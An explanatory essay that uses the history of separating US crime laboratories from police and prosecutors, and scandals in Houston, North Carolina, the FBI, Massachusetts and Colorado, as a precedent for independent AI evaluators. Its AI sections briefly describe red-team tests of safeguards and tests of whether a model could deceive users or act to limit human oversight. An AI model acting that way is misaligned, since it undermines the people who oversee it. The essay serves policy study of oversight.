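# Separating crime laboratories from prosecutors as a precedent for independent AI evaluators

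## What do crime laboratories and AI evaluators have in common?

A crime laboratory examines physical evidence, such as drugs, DNA, fingerprints or bullets, for criminal cases. An AI evaluator is a person or organization that tests an AI system or a company's safety practices and reports the results. Both produce technical findings that other people act on. In the United States, law enforcement agencies have run most public crime laboratories for about a century, even though police and prosecutors rely on the results. AI companies usually decide who may test their models and on what terms, and they often pay for the work.

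### Crime laboratories

*Publicly Funded Forensic Crime Laboratories, 2020* (Brooks, 2023) reports the results of a federal census. In 2020 the United States had 423 public laboratories, with the equivalent of 15,600 full-time staff and a combined budget of about $2 billion. They received 3.3 million requests for analysis from police departments, prosecutors, courts, prisons and other agencies. A third of the requests concerned suspected illegal drugs. Another fifth were for DNA samples from arrested or convicted people, to be added to databases, and almost as many were for toxicology, which tests blood and other biological samples for drugs and poisons. Firearms and toolmarks made up about 7% of requests and fingerprints about 5%.

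The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) created the first American crime laboratory. August Vollmer, a reformer who became chief in 1923, ordered it set up and gave the job to Rex Welsh, a police officer who had taken some college science courses. Welsh began with an out-of-date microscope, a few chemicals and a corner of a police station, according to the LAPD's *Forensic Science Division History*. The first civilian scientist joined in 1929, but sworn officers made up most of the staff until the 1970s.

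In Chicago, by contrast, after the St Valentine's Day Massacre, a gangland shooting in 1929, the foreman of the grand jury used private money to set up a laboratory affiliated with Northwestern University's law school. The city bought it in 1938 and moved the equipment into the police department, according to *Firearm Examiner Training*, a course hosted by Florida International University. The Federal Bureau of Investigation had opened its own laboratory in 1932 with an examiner trained at Northwestern.

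Many forensic techniques began as aids to investigation, according to *Improving Methods, Practice, and Performance in Forensic Science*, a chapter of the 2009 National Academies report that recommended taking laboratories away from police and prosecutors. Police departments wanted help with their cases, and practitioners only later adapted the techniques to proving a case in court.

By the 1960s, police and prosecutors' control of crime laboratories was firmly established. John Jay College of Criminal Justice surveyed the country's laboratories in 1966 with funding from the Law Enforcement Assistance Act (LEAA), and the Justice Department published the results in *Crime Laboratories* in 1968. Most laboratories answered to the chief of detectives, and in two counties the district attorney, the local chief prosecutor, was in charge. The laboratories employed 623 police officers and 459 civilians.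 At every laboratory the researchers visited, the defence had access to the evidence only with the district attorney's permission or a court order. Wisconsin's laboratory had a different legal status because a state statute had made it an independent body serving the courts, the police and defence lawyers. A substantial number of laboratory directors elsewhere wanted something similar, four decades before the 2009 report.

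According to a summary held by the Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs, one study listed arguments for keeping crime laboratories within police departments: they respond more readily to investigators' needs, and they keep evidence secure and information confidential. The study also listed drawbacks, which were accusations of bias, difficulty competing for police funds, and difficulty keeping scientists who dislike a rigid hierarchy and limited pay. The legal scholar Giannelli (2010), in *Independent Crime Laboratories*, calls police influence over laboratory decisions a serious problem, but thinks that decades of entrenchment make complete removal difficult.

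A forensic finding starts with evidence collected at the crime scene, usually by the police. In a 2002 census, 62% of laboratories said that people from outside the laboratory, typically a police unit of evidence technicians, handled most major scenes. *The Forensic Science Community and the Need for Integrated Governance*, another chapter of the National Academies' 2009 report, cites that figure and describes the next steps. Investigators submit items to the laboratory, where an analyst prepares them, runs the tests, interprets the results, signs a report and, if the case requires it, testifies.

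The crime laboratory sends its report to the agency that submitted the evidence. A prosecutor can use it when deciding whether to bring charges, and the defence receives it under disclosure rules that differ from state to state. If the case goes to trial, a judge or jury hears the analyst's conclusion and decides how much weight to give it.

People who rely on a crime laboratory's report may have little information with which to judge it. In 2009 the National Academies found that most laboratory reports left out the methods used and the uncertainty of the result. Some gave little more than a sentence stating that the "plant material in item #1 was identified as marijuana". There were also signs of pressure on the people writing these reports. According to the National Academies, a 2005 survey of laboratory directors by researchers at the State University of New York at Albany found that pressure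 "to get a particular result" rose with a laboratory's casework capacity. The survey measured perceptions, so it cannot show how often analysts gave way.

### AI evaluations

Two kinds of company matter in AI evaluation. The developer builds a model, and the deployer puts it to use, as a bank does when it adds a chatbot to its website. One company may be both.

Evaluators test what a model can do, how it behaves, and how well its safeguards hold. The British government's AI Security Institute described its evaluation methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in its first year, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. "Frontier" systems are the most capable ones of their time. The cheapest test of capability is a set of questions, say on chemistry, which a second AI model marks against a rubric written by experts. The institute compared those marks with human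 experts' scores to check that the automatic grader was sound.

Other capability tests come closer to real use. In an agent evaluation, the model gets software tools and a multi-step task, such as breaking into a practice computer system to find a hidden "flag". In a human uplift study, some people attempt a task with the model's help and others with existing tools such as internet search, and the evaluator compares how well they do. The comparison matters because a model that does very well on exam questions may give a would-be criminal little more help than a search engine does.

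Capability differs from behaviour, because a model may be able to deceive a user or evade human control and yet not do so. The institute tested capability when it examined whether a system could carry out a series of actions on its own in ways that might limit human oversight, and behaviour when it examined whether a model's advice was safe. To test safeguards, evaluators act as attackers and try to extract help that the developer has trained the model to refuse. An evaluation can also cover the company. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) includes the developer's testing procedures, internal controls and interviews with staff among the evidence an evaluator may need. The organizations in the title are private bodies that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems or developers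 against set criteria. Kalkar, Chowdhury and their colleagues work in AI evaluation and have an interest in how the field develops.

A low score may mean only that the evaluator did not try hard enough. Better instructions, extra training on the task, software tools or a way around the safeguards can bring out abilities that a simple test misses. The AI Security Institute conceded that it was still far from finding the most a determined user could achieve. Several of these techniques need the developer's cooperation. Automated tests might take a few days, but thorough work by human experts could take several weeks, and a developer preparing a release may not want to wait.

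Several groups act on evaluation results. A developer may delay a release or strengthen a safeguard, and the institute's testers gave feedback for that purpose. A deployer needs to know whether a model suits its own work, which can be a narrower question than whether the model is dangerous. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that drafts emails and screens job applicants, where only the screening may call for an outside evaluation. They also foresee evaluations for purchasing and insurance.

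Governments use evaluations to track what new AI systems can do, and have begun to write evaluations into law. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual outside audits of catastrophic risk. Under a Connecticut pilot scheme, a company that passes an evaluation can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. The AI Security Institute warned in its first year that the science was too young for an evaluation to certify a system as safe.

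### The shared problem

Crime laboratories and AI evaluators both produce technical findings that outsiders cannot easily check, and both depend on someone with a stake in the result. A juror cannot repeat a DNA test, and a member of the public cannot rerun an evaluation that required an unreleased model, its internal records and weeks of specialist work. Kalkar and colleagues write that developers largely control what evaluators examine, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. They also draw the parallel with forensic science, which they say had to build safeguards because expertise and good intentions did not protect examiners from bias.

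Accreditation gives most crime laboratories an outside check that AI evaluators so far lack. About nine in ten laboratories were accredited in 2020, according to Brooks, meaning that an outside body had formally recognized that they met a published standard. Kalkar and colleagues report that neither the criteria nor the institutions for accrediting AI evaluators exist yet.

### Six kinds of independence

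"Independent" covers several arrangements, and a laboratory or evaluator can have some of them without the others.

*Management* concerns who appoints, directs and can dismiss the people in charge. A laboratory director who reports to a police chief is not independent in this sense, and neither is the head of a developer's own testing team, however scrupulous they are.

Whoever manages a laboratory often controls its *budget* too. On the form for its 2024 laboratory census, the Bureau of Justice Statistics defines "administrative oversight" as oversight of both staffing and budget. But funding can also create pressure on its own. A police laboratory has to compete with the rest of its department for funds. Brooks records that in 2020 a fifth of laboratories got some of their income from asset forfeiture, the property that authorities confiscate in connection with crime. In AI, the clearest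 case is an evaluator that depends on fees from the developers it tests. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the hope of repeat business gives such an evaluator a reason to be lenient.

The reform proposed in 2009 was administrative separation, which means that the people who use a laboratory's findings do not control its management, staffing or budget. Separation does not necessarily change who picks the examiner, what material the laboratory receives, whom its staff know or who sees the report.

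Letting an interested party choose the examiner can undermine even a body with its own management and money. A prosecutor who hires an outside scientist chooses whose opinion the court will hear. AI developers make a similar choice when they invite or commission an evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues compare these developers to banks that, before the 2008 financial crisis, paid agencies to rate their securities and went to another agency if the first refused the top grade.

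Crime laboratories and AI evaluators also both depend on others for *access to material*. Police officers shape a laboratory's finding when they decide what to collect at a crime scene. Kalkar and colleagues describe an AI example from Michigan, where the state's unemployment agency relied on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for data about an automated system. When the state's auditor general asked for that data, the agency failed to supply it completely, credibly or on time. The audits suffered even though the auditor was part of the state government and had no need to please the company.

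*Staff ties* are the careers, friendships and shared outlook that connect examiners with people who have a stake in their findings. The police officers who staffed crime laboratories in the 1960s obviously had such ties. Civilian scientists can have them too, and the National Academies noted in 2009 that people often saw practitioners in public laboratories as part of the prosecution team. AI evaluators come from a small pool that overlaps heavily with developers' staff, and Kalkar and colleagues worry that the two groups have the same ideas about which risks matter.

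Increasing one kind of independence sometimes reduces another. In September 2026, the developers Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. That should let evaluators examine far more, but it also means they work every day alongside the people whose product they are judging.

The last kind is *control over publication*, the power to decide who learns of a result. When a laboratory reports only to the police, the police initially decide whether anyone else learns of an unhelpful finding. A developer has the same power if its agreement with an evaluator lets it hold back a report. Kalkar and colleagues report secondhand that tensions over publishing had arisen under the new embedded arrangements by the autumn of 2026.

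The powerful party wants a different result in each field. Police and prosecutors who send in evidence generally hope it will tie their suspect to the crime, so a laboratory that favors them risks helping to convict an innocent person. A developer generally hopes its model will be found safe to release, so an evaluator that favors the developer is more likely to overlook a danger. The developer's wishes are sometimes mixed, however, because a high score on a capability test may also help sell the product.

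## What did the 2009 National Academy of Sciences report recommend, and what came of it?

In November 2005 Congress authorized the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government under a congressional charter, to study forensic science. The Senate had noted a great deal of analysis of what DNA testing needed and almost none of what the rest of the field needed. The Senate's instructions, which the National Academies' *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009) reprints, were mostly practical. The study was to assess what laboratories, medical examiners and coroners lacked, suggest how to train more scientists, spread good practice, and look at fingerprint databases and homeland security. Nothing on the list concerned who should run a laboratory, though the last item allowed those conducting the study to add issues of their own.

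The report came from a committee of 17 that met eight times between January 2007 and November 2008. Harry Edwards, a federal appeals judge, and Constantine Gatsonis, a biostatistician at Brown University, co-chaired it. The roster in the National Academies' press release, *'Badly Fragmented' Forensic Science System Needs Overhaul* (18 February 2009), includes the director of Virginia's state laboratory, two medical examiners, chemists, statisticians and lawyers, but no serving police chief or prosecutor. The National Institute of Justice, a research agency within the Justice Department, paid for the work. The report nevertheless advised Congress not to put the department in charge of forensic science.

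### The finding on forensic methods

The committee concluded that nuclear DNA analysis was the only method rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person or source consistently and with a high degree of certainty. Scientists had tested it extensively before investigators began using it. They had also measured how much genes vary from person to person, which lets an examiner quantify the chance that a declared match is wrong. Nobody had done comparable studies of large populations for fingerprints or toolmarks.

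The other methods still had some value. Chemical and biological tests, such as toxicology, generally had a firmer basis than expert comparisons of patterns, and fingerprints had been studied more than bite marks. Comparing hairs under a microscope might narrow the pool of suspects, even if it could not identify one person. But the committee found claims of a zero error rate for fingerprint analysis implausible. It offered no opinion on past convictions.

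The committee saw little prospect that judges without scientific training, deciding one case at a time, could repair whole disciplines, so most of its 13 recommendations concern the laboratories and the research behind them. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, federal trial judges have had to make sure that scientific testimony is reliable. In published criminal cases, however, they rarely excluded or restricted prosecution experts, and appeals courts routinely let those rulings stand, though the committee warned that published opinions are an incomplete sample.

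### Recommendation 4

Recommendation 4 asked Congress to provide incentive funds to a new federal institute, which would pass them to state and local governments. The money was for removing "all public forensic laboratories and facilities" from "the administrative control of law enforcement ...".

The committee proposed an incentive because Congress cannot easily tell states how to organize their police. Many laboratories were short of money, and the committee thought that conditional federal grants could change a lot. But a state that preferred its existing arrangements could decline the grant. The committee named no sum and left the Congressional Budget Office to estimate the cost of its whole program.

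The case for removing laboratories from police departments takes up one paragraph of chapter 6 and is mostly about management. A laboratory administrator in a police department reports to the head of the department. The National Academies argued that the director of a laboratory outside the department would have "an equal voice" with police chiefs, prosecutors and other officials in decisions that affected both the laboratory and their agencies. The director could then refuse a police chief's request without defying a superior. The laboratory could also decide which cases to take first and how to spend its money, and it would no longer compete with the rest of the police department for funds.

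The report also describes a difference in culture, since a scientific laboratory and a police force have different missions. The committee expected independence to resolve most of the pressure this difference puts on scientists. According to the report's summary, scientists who have to answer a question for a particular case sometimes face pressure to give up proper methods for speed.

This is a plausible argument from how organizations work, but the paragraph cites no study comparing police-run laboratories with separate ones. The committee also conceded that it could not fully assess the size of the bias problem, because the field had done too little to address it. It warned of a general risk of bias for scientists hired by police or prosecutors' offices, as well as for those who work within them. A laboratory with its own director and budget would still do most of its work at the request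 of police and prosecutors.

The report is unclear about how fully laboratories should separate from law enforcement. In chapter 6 the committee wrote that public laboratories should ideally be "independent of or autonomous within law enforcement agencies". Recommendation 4 opens with the same choice but then calls for removing every public laboratory from the administrative control of police and prosecutors. An independent laboratory would be a separate agency, while an autonomous one might formally remain part of the police department but have its own budget and a director whom the chief could not overrule.

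The two passages are compatible if "administrative control" means power over budget and staff, because a laboratory could then control its own budget and staff while remaining part of a law enforcement agency. But the committee did not define how much autonomy was enough or say who would check. A state could turn a police bureau into a division, rename it and say it had followed the recommendation.

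### The institute that would have paid for it

Recommendation 4 relied on Recommendation 1, which called for an independent National Institute of Forensic Science that would distribute the money for separation. The institute would also set standards for accrediting laboratories and certifying examiners, fund research, and give conditional grants to state and local laboratories.

The committee looked for an existing agency that could do this and found none. The National Science Foundation had experience funding research but few ties to forensic science. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, had a good but modest forensic program, and the committee doubted that practitioners would accept it as a leader. The committee also reached a strong consensus against using any unit of the Justice Department. The department's job is to enforce the law,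 whereas forensic science should be equally available to defendants, and the committee feared that the department's place on the prosecution side could produce subtle biases. The committee applied the same reasoning to city police laboratories.

The committee wrote that its remaining recommendations were "crucially tied" to the new institute, but that it supported their core ideas even if Congress delayed creating it. Recommendation 4, however, was a spending plan, and without the institute there was nobody to carry it out.

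Two neighbouring recommendations addressed problems that separation would not fix, since an independent laboratory can still use an unvalidated method and its examiners can still learn that the suspect has confessed. Recommendation 3 called for research into whether forensic methods are valid and how accurate they are, using realistic cases and a representative sample of examiners and laboratories. Recommendation 5 called for studies of human error and observer bias, including whether knowing the suspect's background or the investigator's theory changes an examiner's results. The institute would then write procedures to reduce such effects.

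### The response in Washington

Police chiefs and many laboratory directors opposed Recommendation 4. Some critics argued that the committee had focused on wrongful convictions and neglected "errors of impunity," which are failures to identify or punish the guilty.

But laboratory directors did not all agree. Lab Manager's *What Is Forensic Independence and Why It Matters in Criminal Justice* quotes Rick Workman, director of the police laboratory in Henderson, Nevada, as speaking of "a perceived and, in some cases, actual bias."

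Congress never created the institute. In 2011 Senator Patrick Leahy introduced a bill to create an Office of Forensic Science inside the Justice Department, although the committee had said the institute should not go there. The bill did not become law.

The nearest substitute was the National Commission on Forensic Science, which the Justice Department and NIST set up in 2013. Its members included scientists, laboratory directors, judges, police, prosecutors and defence lawyers. On its advice, Attorney General Loretta Lynch told the department's examiners and prosecutors in 2016 to stop using the phrase "reasonable scientific certainty". But the commission could only advise, and it had no grants to offer a city willing to move its laboratory out of police control. In April 2017 Lynch's successor, Jeff Sessions, let the commission's charter expire and brought its work inside the department.

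The work on standards lasted longer. In 2014 NIST created the Organization of Scientific Area Committees, in which several hundred practitioners and researchers review forensic standards and publish a list of those they endorse. It took over from working groups led by the FBI Laboratory, so this part of the work did move away from a law enforcement agency. The committees cannot make a laboratory adopt a standard. They have used the federal laboratory census to see how widely laboratories have adopted the standards, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *2024 Census of Publicly Funded Forensic Crime Laboratories* (2025), the bureau's request for permission to run its next survey.

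After the report, the government also funded a multi-university center to develop statistical tools for forensic science, according to *First impressions matter*, a study of statistical reporting in fingerprint analysis. The government took up parts of the report's agenda on standards and research, but it never offered the payments that were supposed to bring about separation.

### Which laboratories moved, and how many have not

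Some states and cities acted without the money. The Innocence Project, which represents wrongly convicted people, listed them in testimony included in the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *2023 Senate Standing Committee Minutes* (2023). It counted the state laboratories of Alabama, Rhode Island, Arkansas, Delaware and Virginia as already outside the control of police and prosecutors before 2009. Washington, D.C. and Connecticut passed laws to create independent laboratories in 2011 and 2012. North Carolina and Wisconsin took steps towards administrative separation in 2011 and 2019, and Houston and Austin, Texas, also created independent laboratories. The Innocence Project says that policymakers cited the 2009 report in every case after its publication, although Houston and Austin were also responding to mismanagement by their police.

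The list covers very different arrangements. Connecticut's laboratory belongs to the Department of Emergency Services and Public Protection, which also includes the state police. Wisconsin's was an independent body under state law in the 1960s, but by 2018 it was a bureau of the state's Department of Justice. That year, consultants from Florida International University found that law enforcement influenced decisions about the laboratory's scientific work. In 2019 the governor approved a plan to make it a separate division within the same department, with more direct control over purchasing and hiring.

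There is no published official count of how many public laboratories remain under law enforcement. In 2009 the National Academies wrote that police departments and similar agencies ran most of them. Garrett's *The Costs and Benefits of Forensics* (2020) still described most laboratories as divisions of law enforcement, citing a 2015 book, but gave no percentage.

The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *2020 Census of Publicly Funded Forensic Crime Laboratories* asked each laboratory what kind of agency had administrative oversight of it. The choices included a law enforcement agency, a department of forensic science, a government attorney's office and a public health agency. Brooks's bulletin on the results omits the answers and sorts the 423 laboratories only by level of government: 208 state, 103 county, 72 municipal and 40 federal. Readers can't tell from those figures how many laboratories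 are part of law enforcement, since a state laboratory may belong to the state police or to a science department.

The evidence so far supports nothing more precise than "most," but the bureau makes the census data available through a public archive, so a researcher could try to work out the share. The bureau planned to cover 453 laboratories in the next round, in 2025, but does not appear to have published the results yet.

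### North Dakota's attempt to reverse course

In North Dakota, the dispute in 2023 was over whether to undo an existing separation. The state laboratory belonged to the Department of Health until 2003. Legislators then moved it to the attorney general's office, closer to law enforcement, but required that it "be administratively separated from the bureau of criminal investigation", the office's detective branch. Senate Bill 2131, introduced in January 2023, would have deleted that requirement.

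Attorney General Drew Wrigley wanted the bureau to run the laboratory as part of a plan to deal with a backlog that included untested sexual assault kits. Associations of police chiefs, sheriffs and other officers testified in favor. Two organizations that help victims of sexual assault testified against the move, even though their clients were waiting for results. One of them feared that defense lawyers would demand independent retests and delay cases further. Hope Olson, who had directed the laboratory for about 13 years, also objected. In a high-profile murder case, Olson had been asked about being in "cahoots" with the attorney general and the bureau, and had answered that the laboratory and the bureau were separate divisions.

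Opponents argued that the backlog came from a lack of funding. The Innocence Project, officially neutral on the bill, blamed 2017 budget cuts that had reduced the staff and ended work in two forensic disciplines. It also warned that changing the management would take time and might make the delays worse. The same warning applies to separating a laboratory, because that disrupts its management just as much.

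The hearing also showed that the 2009 report could be interpreted in different ways. The Innocence Project told senators that North Dakota's arrangement already met the recommendation. Keith Findley, a law professor who opposed the bill, thought following it would mean removing the laboratory from the attorney general's office altogether. Findley's reading is closer to the operative words of Recommendation 4, but the phrase "autonomous within" supports the Innocence Project's.

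On 3 February the Senate's State and Local Government Committee replaced the whole text of the bill with a grant of $388,000 for one new position and operating expenses. The appropriations committee advised against that too. The full Senate rejected the bill on 15 February, according to Plural Policy's *SB 2131* (2023). The official record, the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *A BILL for an Act to provide an appropriation*, lists 2 votes in favor and 44 against. By then the bill was only about money, so the result doesn't show how senators would have voted on police control. The separation requirement survived because the first committee had already dropped the plan to remove it. A bill on the laboratory that both chambers passed in 2025 still included the requirement, according to a summary by PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation.

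## What went wrong in the laboratory scandals, and would separation have prevented it?

Official inquiries into five scandals provide more evidence than the general argument in the 2009 report. Whether each scandal would still have happened under administrative separation is a matter of judgement. Massachusetts comes closest to a real test, because its public health department ran the two drug laboratories that failed.

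### Houston: neglect in a police laboratory

The Houston Police Department ran its own laboratory, and no outsider audited it until December 2002, a month after a television station broadcast an exposé of its DNA work. The department closed the DNA section within a week of the audit. This chronology comes from Michael Bromwich's *Lessons Learned from the Investigation of the HPD Crime Lab*. Bromwich, a former Justice Department official, led the inquiry that the city commissioned after two more years of bad press.

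Josiah Sutton, who had gone to prison for rape as a teenager, was freed on bond in March 2003 after a retest showed that he could not have committed the crime. His lawyer called him lucky because a little evidence was left to test. The Los Angeles Times article *DNA Lab's Woes Cast Doubt on 68 Prison Terms* reported that the laboratory often used up its samples in the first test, leaving defence lawyers with nothing to check.

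Bromwich's team reviewed more than 3,500 cases. They found major issues in 43 of 135 DNA cases from 1993 to 2002, or 32%. They also found major issues in 180 of 850 cases from 1980 to 1992 that involved serology, the typing of blood and other fluids that preceded DNA testing, and in which the defendant had gone to prison. A "major issue" was a problem that cast significant doubt on the work, the results or the analyst's conclusions. It did not mean that the defendant was innocent. The two-year, $5.3 million inquiry did not examine whether the bad work had affected the verdicts. Bromwich said somebody still needed to do that, according to the Innocence Project's *Houston lab probe leads to more questions*.

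Most of what Bromwich found was neglect. The roof leaked, salaries were below the market rate, and the managers had given up on accreditation. Easton reported for the Associated Press that the DNA section went six years without proper supervision. The section's head, Jim Bolding, said he had warned his superiors about short staffing from 1998 onwards. The police chief said he had heard nothing about the problem until the summer of 2002, according to the Herald-Standard's *Houston police lab problems result in reexamination of cases*. The director of an independent laboratory could have complained directly to the city's politicians, though they might not have funded more staff either.

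Some of the misconduct favoured the police. Analysts in Houston left reliable results out of their reports, including some that might have helped clear suspects, according to a summary of the *Fifth Report of the Independent Investigator for the Houston Police Department* (2006). In the drug section, investigators heard of four cases of "drylabbing", or reporting the result of a test that nobody performed. In one, the invented result supported the police's suspicions, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Independent investigation reports Houston crime lab faked test results*.

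Bromwich found that when the laboratory's managers tried to discipline staff for drylabbing, people higher in the chain of command overruled them. This is the best evidence for separation, because a director who did not answer to the police could have enforced the discipline, or at least would have had fewer people to persuade.

The police leadership was not always defensive. In fall 2004 the police chief asked for a halt to executions of people convicted in the county until the laboratory had reviewed its old files. The governor refused, according to Giannelli's *Wrongful Convictions and Forensic Science* (2006). By 2007 the department had replaced all of the laboratory's upper management and DNA staff, according to the Houston Police Department's *Police Chief's Statement on Independent Investigator's Final Report* (2007).

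Bromwich's final report called for new tests in at least 413 cases, according to the Innocence Project's *New tests urged in audit of Houston lab* (2007). It also set out how officials should check the convictions of up to 600 people, 14 of whom the state had already executed. The mayor, the police chief and the district attorney agreed that hundreds of cases needed review. But they rejected a "special master", an outsider who would oversee the process, according to press coverage quoted in *The final HPD lab report* (2007). The city later moved the work to an independent laboratory.

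### North Carolina: the missing second test

North Carolina's State Bureau of Investigation ran the state crime laboratory under the attorney general. The laboratory's blood unit used a quick test that reacts to blood and some other substances, then a more specific test meant to confirm that the sample was blood. When the first test was positive and the second was negative or inconclusive, analysts often reported "chemical indications" of blood and left out the second result.

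One such report helped convict Greg Taylor of murder in 1993. It described indications of blood on Taylor's truck, although the laboratory's notes recorded negative follow-up tests. A panel of three judges declared Taylor innocent in February 2010, after about 17 years in prison. Attorney General Roy Cooper then asked two former FBI officials, Chris Swecker and Michael Wolf, to review the unit's work.

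Swecker and Wolf reviewed more than 15,000 files from 1987 to 2003 and published their findings in August 2010. They identified about 230 cases in which the laboratory's report omitted or misstated a result. In a handful, the laboratory's report contradicted the analyst's notes. Three of the defendants had been executed. The reviewers did not try to decide who was guilty, and many of these cases had other evidence.

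Several analysts in the unit wrote reports this way, and written guidance from 1997 endorsed the wording. The wording suited the investigators and prosecutors who had asked for the tests, and it kept defence lawyers from seeing the result that would have helped them most.

Administrative separation would more plausibly have made a difference here than in the other four scandals. A director who answered equally to both sides would have had less reason to approve the guidance. But a rule giving the defence the full laboratory notes would have exposed the practice whoever ran the laboratory, and probably sooner. After the review, prosecutors and defence lawyers began re-examining the affected cases, and the bureau dismissed Duane Deaver, the analyst in Taylor's case. The changes that lawmakers began in 2011 took the laboratory out of the bureau but left it in the attorney general's department.

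### The FBI: a method that could not support the claims

For decades, FBI examiners compared hairs under a microscope and testified to juries about what they found. Nobody knew how common any set of visible features was in the population, so an examiner could properly say only that two hairs looked alike. Many went further, saying that the hair came from the defendant, giving odds, or mentioning how rarely they had confused two people's hairs in a long career.

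The Justice Department and the FBI began a review of hair testimony in 2012, after DNA tests cleared three men in Washington, D.C. whom FBI examiners had linked to crimes by their hair. Working with the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, they identified nearly 3,000 older cases to check. The first results, announced in April 2015, showed that hair testimony contained erroneous statements in 257 of the 268 trials where it had helped the prosecution. Of the 28 examiners, 26 had made such statements. Thirty-three of the trials had ended in a death sentence.

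An erroneous statement here means an exaggerated one, so the hair may still have been the defendant's. A separate 2002 study gives some idea of how often such hairs come from someone else. The FBI scientists Max Houck and Bruce Budowle tested the mitochondrial DNA of 80 pairs of hairs that examiners had associated under the microscope, and nine of the pairs came from different people.

The examiners worked for the FBI, and their exaggerations helped the prosecution, which had asked for the work. The review can't establish the case for separation that this suggests, because it covered only testimony that favoured the prosecution and would have missed similar exaggeration in favour of a defendant. The FBI had also taught hair comparison to several hundred state and local examiners, so the same claims could reach a courtroom from any kind of laboratory. An independent director might have been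 quicker to ask for evidence behind the method, but the field lacked the research that Recommendation 3 of the 2009 report called for, limits on what examiners may say, and somebody to read the transcripts.

For federal prisoners, the department agreed not to argue that their challenges came too late, and it offered free DNA testing. State prosecutors had to decide for themselves what to do about state convictions, which made up most of the total.

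### Massachusetts: two failures under a health department

Until July 2012 the Massachusetts Department of Public Health ran the two drug laboratories at the centre of the state's scandals, the Hinton laboratory in Boston and a smaller one in Amherst. The police sent in the drugs, but they did not hire the chemists, set their pay or appoint their managers. Formally, this was close to the separation the National Academies had asked for.

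Annie Dookhan joined the Hinton laboratory in 2003 and reported far more results than her colleagues. She looked at batches of similar samples, tested a few and reported the rest as though she had tested them all. When a later check contradicted her, she sometimes added a known drug to the sample to make it match her result. Colleagues had doubts about her output for years, but her supervisors did little. In June 2011 she took about 90 samples from the evidence room without signing for them, then forged a colleague's initials in the logbook. Managers stopped her from testing samples but were slow to tell anyone outside the laboratory.

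The State Police took over the laboratory on 1 July 2012 under a budget law passed for other reasons. Within two months Dookhan had confessed to their detectives and the state had closed the laboratory. She pleaded guilty in 2013 and was sentenced to three to five years in prison. In March 2014 the state inspector general concluded that she was the only chemist there who had committed such fraud, and blamed the laboratory's directors and the health department for lax supervision. In 2017 the courts dismissed more than 21,000 drug cases in which she had been involved.

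Sonja Farak, a chemist at the Amherst laboratory, was addicted to drugs and took them at work for about eight years, at first from the laboratory's reference supplies and later from police evidence. A colleague noticed missing samples in January 2013. The State Police had been running the laboratory for half a year by then, and they had not caught her either. Lawyers in the attorney general's office then withheld records showing how long she had been using drugs. In 2017 a judge called this a fraud on the court. The following year the state's highest court ordered thousands more convictions dismissed, including many in which another Amherst chemist had done the testing.

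Supporters of separation reply that Dookhan's laboratory was independent in its management and budget, but its staff had ties to prosecutors, and police and prosecutors were still its only real customers. Dookhan exchanged friendly e-mails with prosecutors, one of whom resigned when the e-mails became public, and she seems to have seen herself as on their side. In 2014 the state's highest court ruled that her misconduct counted as the government's, even though she worked for a health agency.

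That is a fair description, but it doesn't support Recommendation 4, which was about management and budget. Massachusetts had already met that recommendation and still had one of the largest mass dismissals of convictions in American history. Health department control may even have made things worse, since drug evidence had little to do with the department's main work and its leaders paid the laboratory little attention. Afterwards the state put drug testing under the State Police, the opposite of the national recommendation. One state's experience can't show that separation does harm, but it does show that a laboratory outside police control can go badly wrong for years.

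### Colorado: the star analyst

The Colorado Bureau of Investigation, a state detective agency, runs the laboratory where Yvonne "Missy" Woods tested DNA for 29 years. In September 2023, an intern there was studying whether certain swabs from sexual assault kits were worth taking and noticed that one of two linked values was missing from a 2018 case of Woods's. The instrument calculates the amount of male DNA from the number of copying cycles it needs to detect that DNA, so one value can't exist without the other, and somebody had deleted the missing one. Staff then searched Woods's other spreadsheets and found more than 30 such cases within days, according to the bureau's internal affairs report, *Report of Investigation* (Hassenstab, 2024).

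Much of the tampering involved reagent blanks, which are control samples that go through the whole process with no evidence in them and so should contain no DNA. If DNA turns up in one, it may have contaminated the batch, and the analyst has to stop and find the source. Woods hid such results instead. By February 2024 the bureau had counted 443 cases in which the figures for a blank differed from those on the instrument, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. In another 153 a value was missing. In 24 she had ignored an entire run and repeated it with cleaner blanks, which suggested that she had diluted or replaced them.

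Woods's motive seems to have been speed. According to an arrest affidavit, she told investigators that she had changed data to finish cases more quickly. A witness told Hassenstab that Woods was a "high-producer" who worked a lot of overtime, and that other scientists thought she cut corners to stay on top.

The bureau missed two good chances to stop her. According to The Colorado Sun, a colleague questioned her testing in a case in 2014 and told a technical leader. In 2018 a reviewer compared her worksheet with the instrument's data and found that she had deleted values. Managers took her off casework in July and put her back in November. In 2021 the laboratory closed its file on the incident after a supervisor confirmed that nothing similar had happened since.

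The *Forensic Services Audit and Assessment Report* (2025), written by the state's hired consultants, Forward Resolutions, blames the laboratory's former leaders. Staff told the consultants that these leaders valued quantity of work over thoroughness and treated the most productive analysts as stars. Some employees were afraid to criticize a favourite. The consultants did not review Woods's casework. The ACLU of Colorado had objected beforehand that the bureau's own executives would oversee the audit.

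Forward Resolutions nevertheless recommended making the laboratory a separate division of the Department of Public Safety, the bureau's parent agency. It argued that police control creates a conflict of interest, and it had some local evidence. Bureau detectives had offices inside laboratory buildings in Pueblo and Grand Junction, and some laboratory staff felt pressure to update them on cases or to put the bureau's work first. But that pressure was about priority, and Forward Resolutions gave no example of a detective influencing a result.

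Hassenstab's interviews make it hard to blame the police hierarchy for the decision in 2018. Laboratory managers had already decided how to deal with Woods when one of them briefed a senior official, whose name is redacted, for about 15 minutes. That manager could not recall whether data manipulation came up. A retired official whom Hassenstab asked about the briefing did not remember it, and said that a report of dishonesty would have led to an immediate internal affairs investigation. Such accounts may be self-serving. Still, the laboratory's own scientists made the decision, and separating the laboratory from the police would have left it with them.

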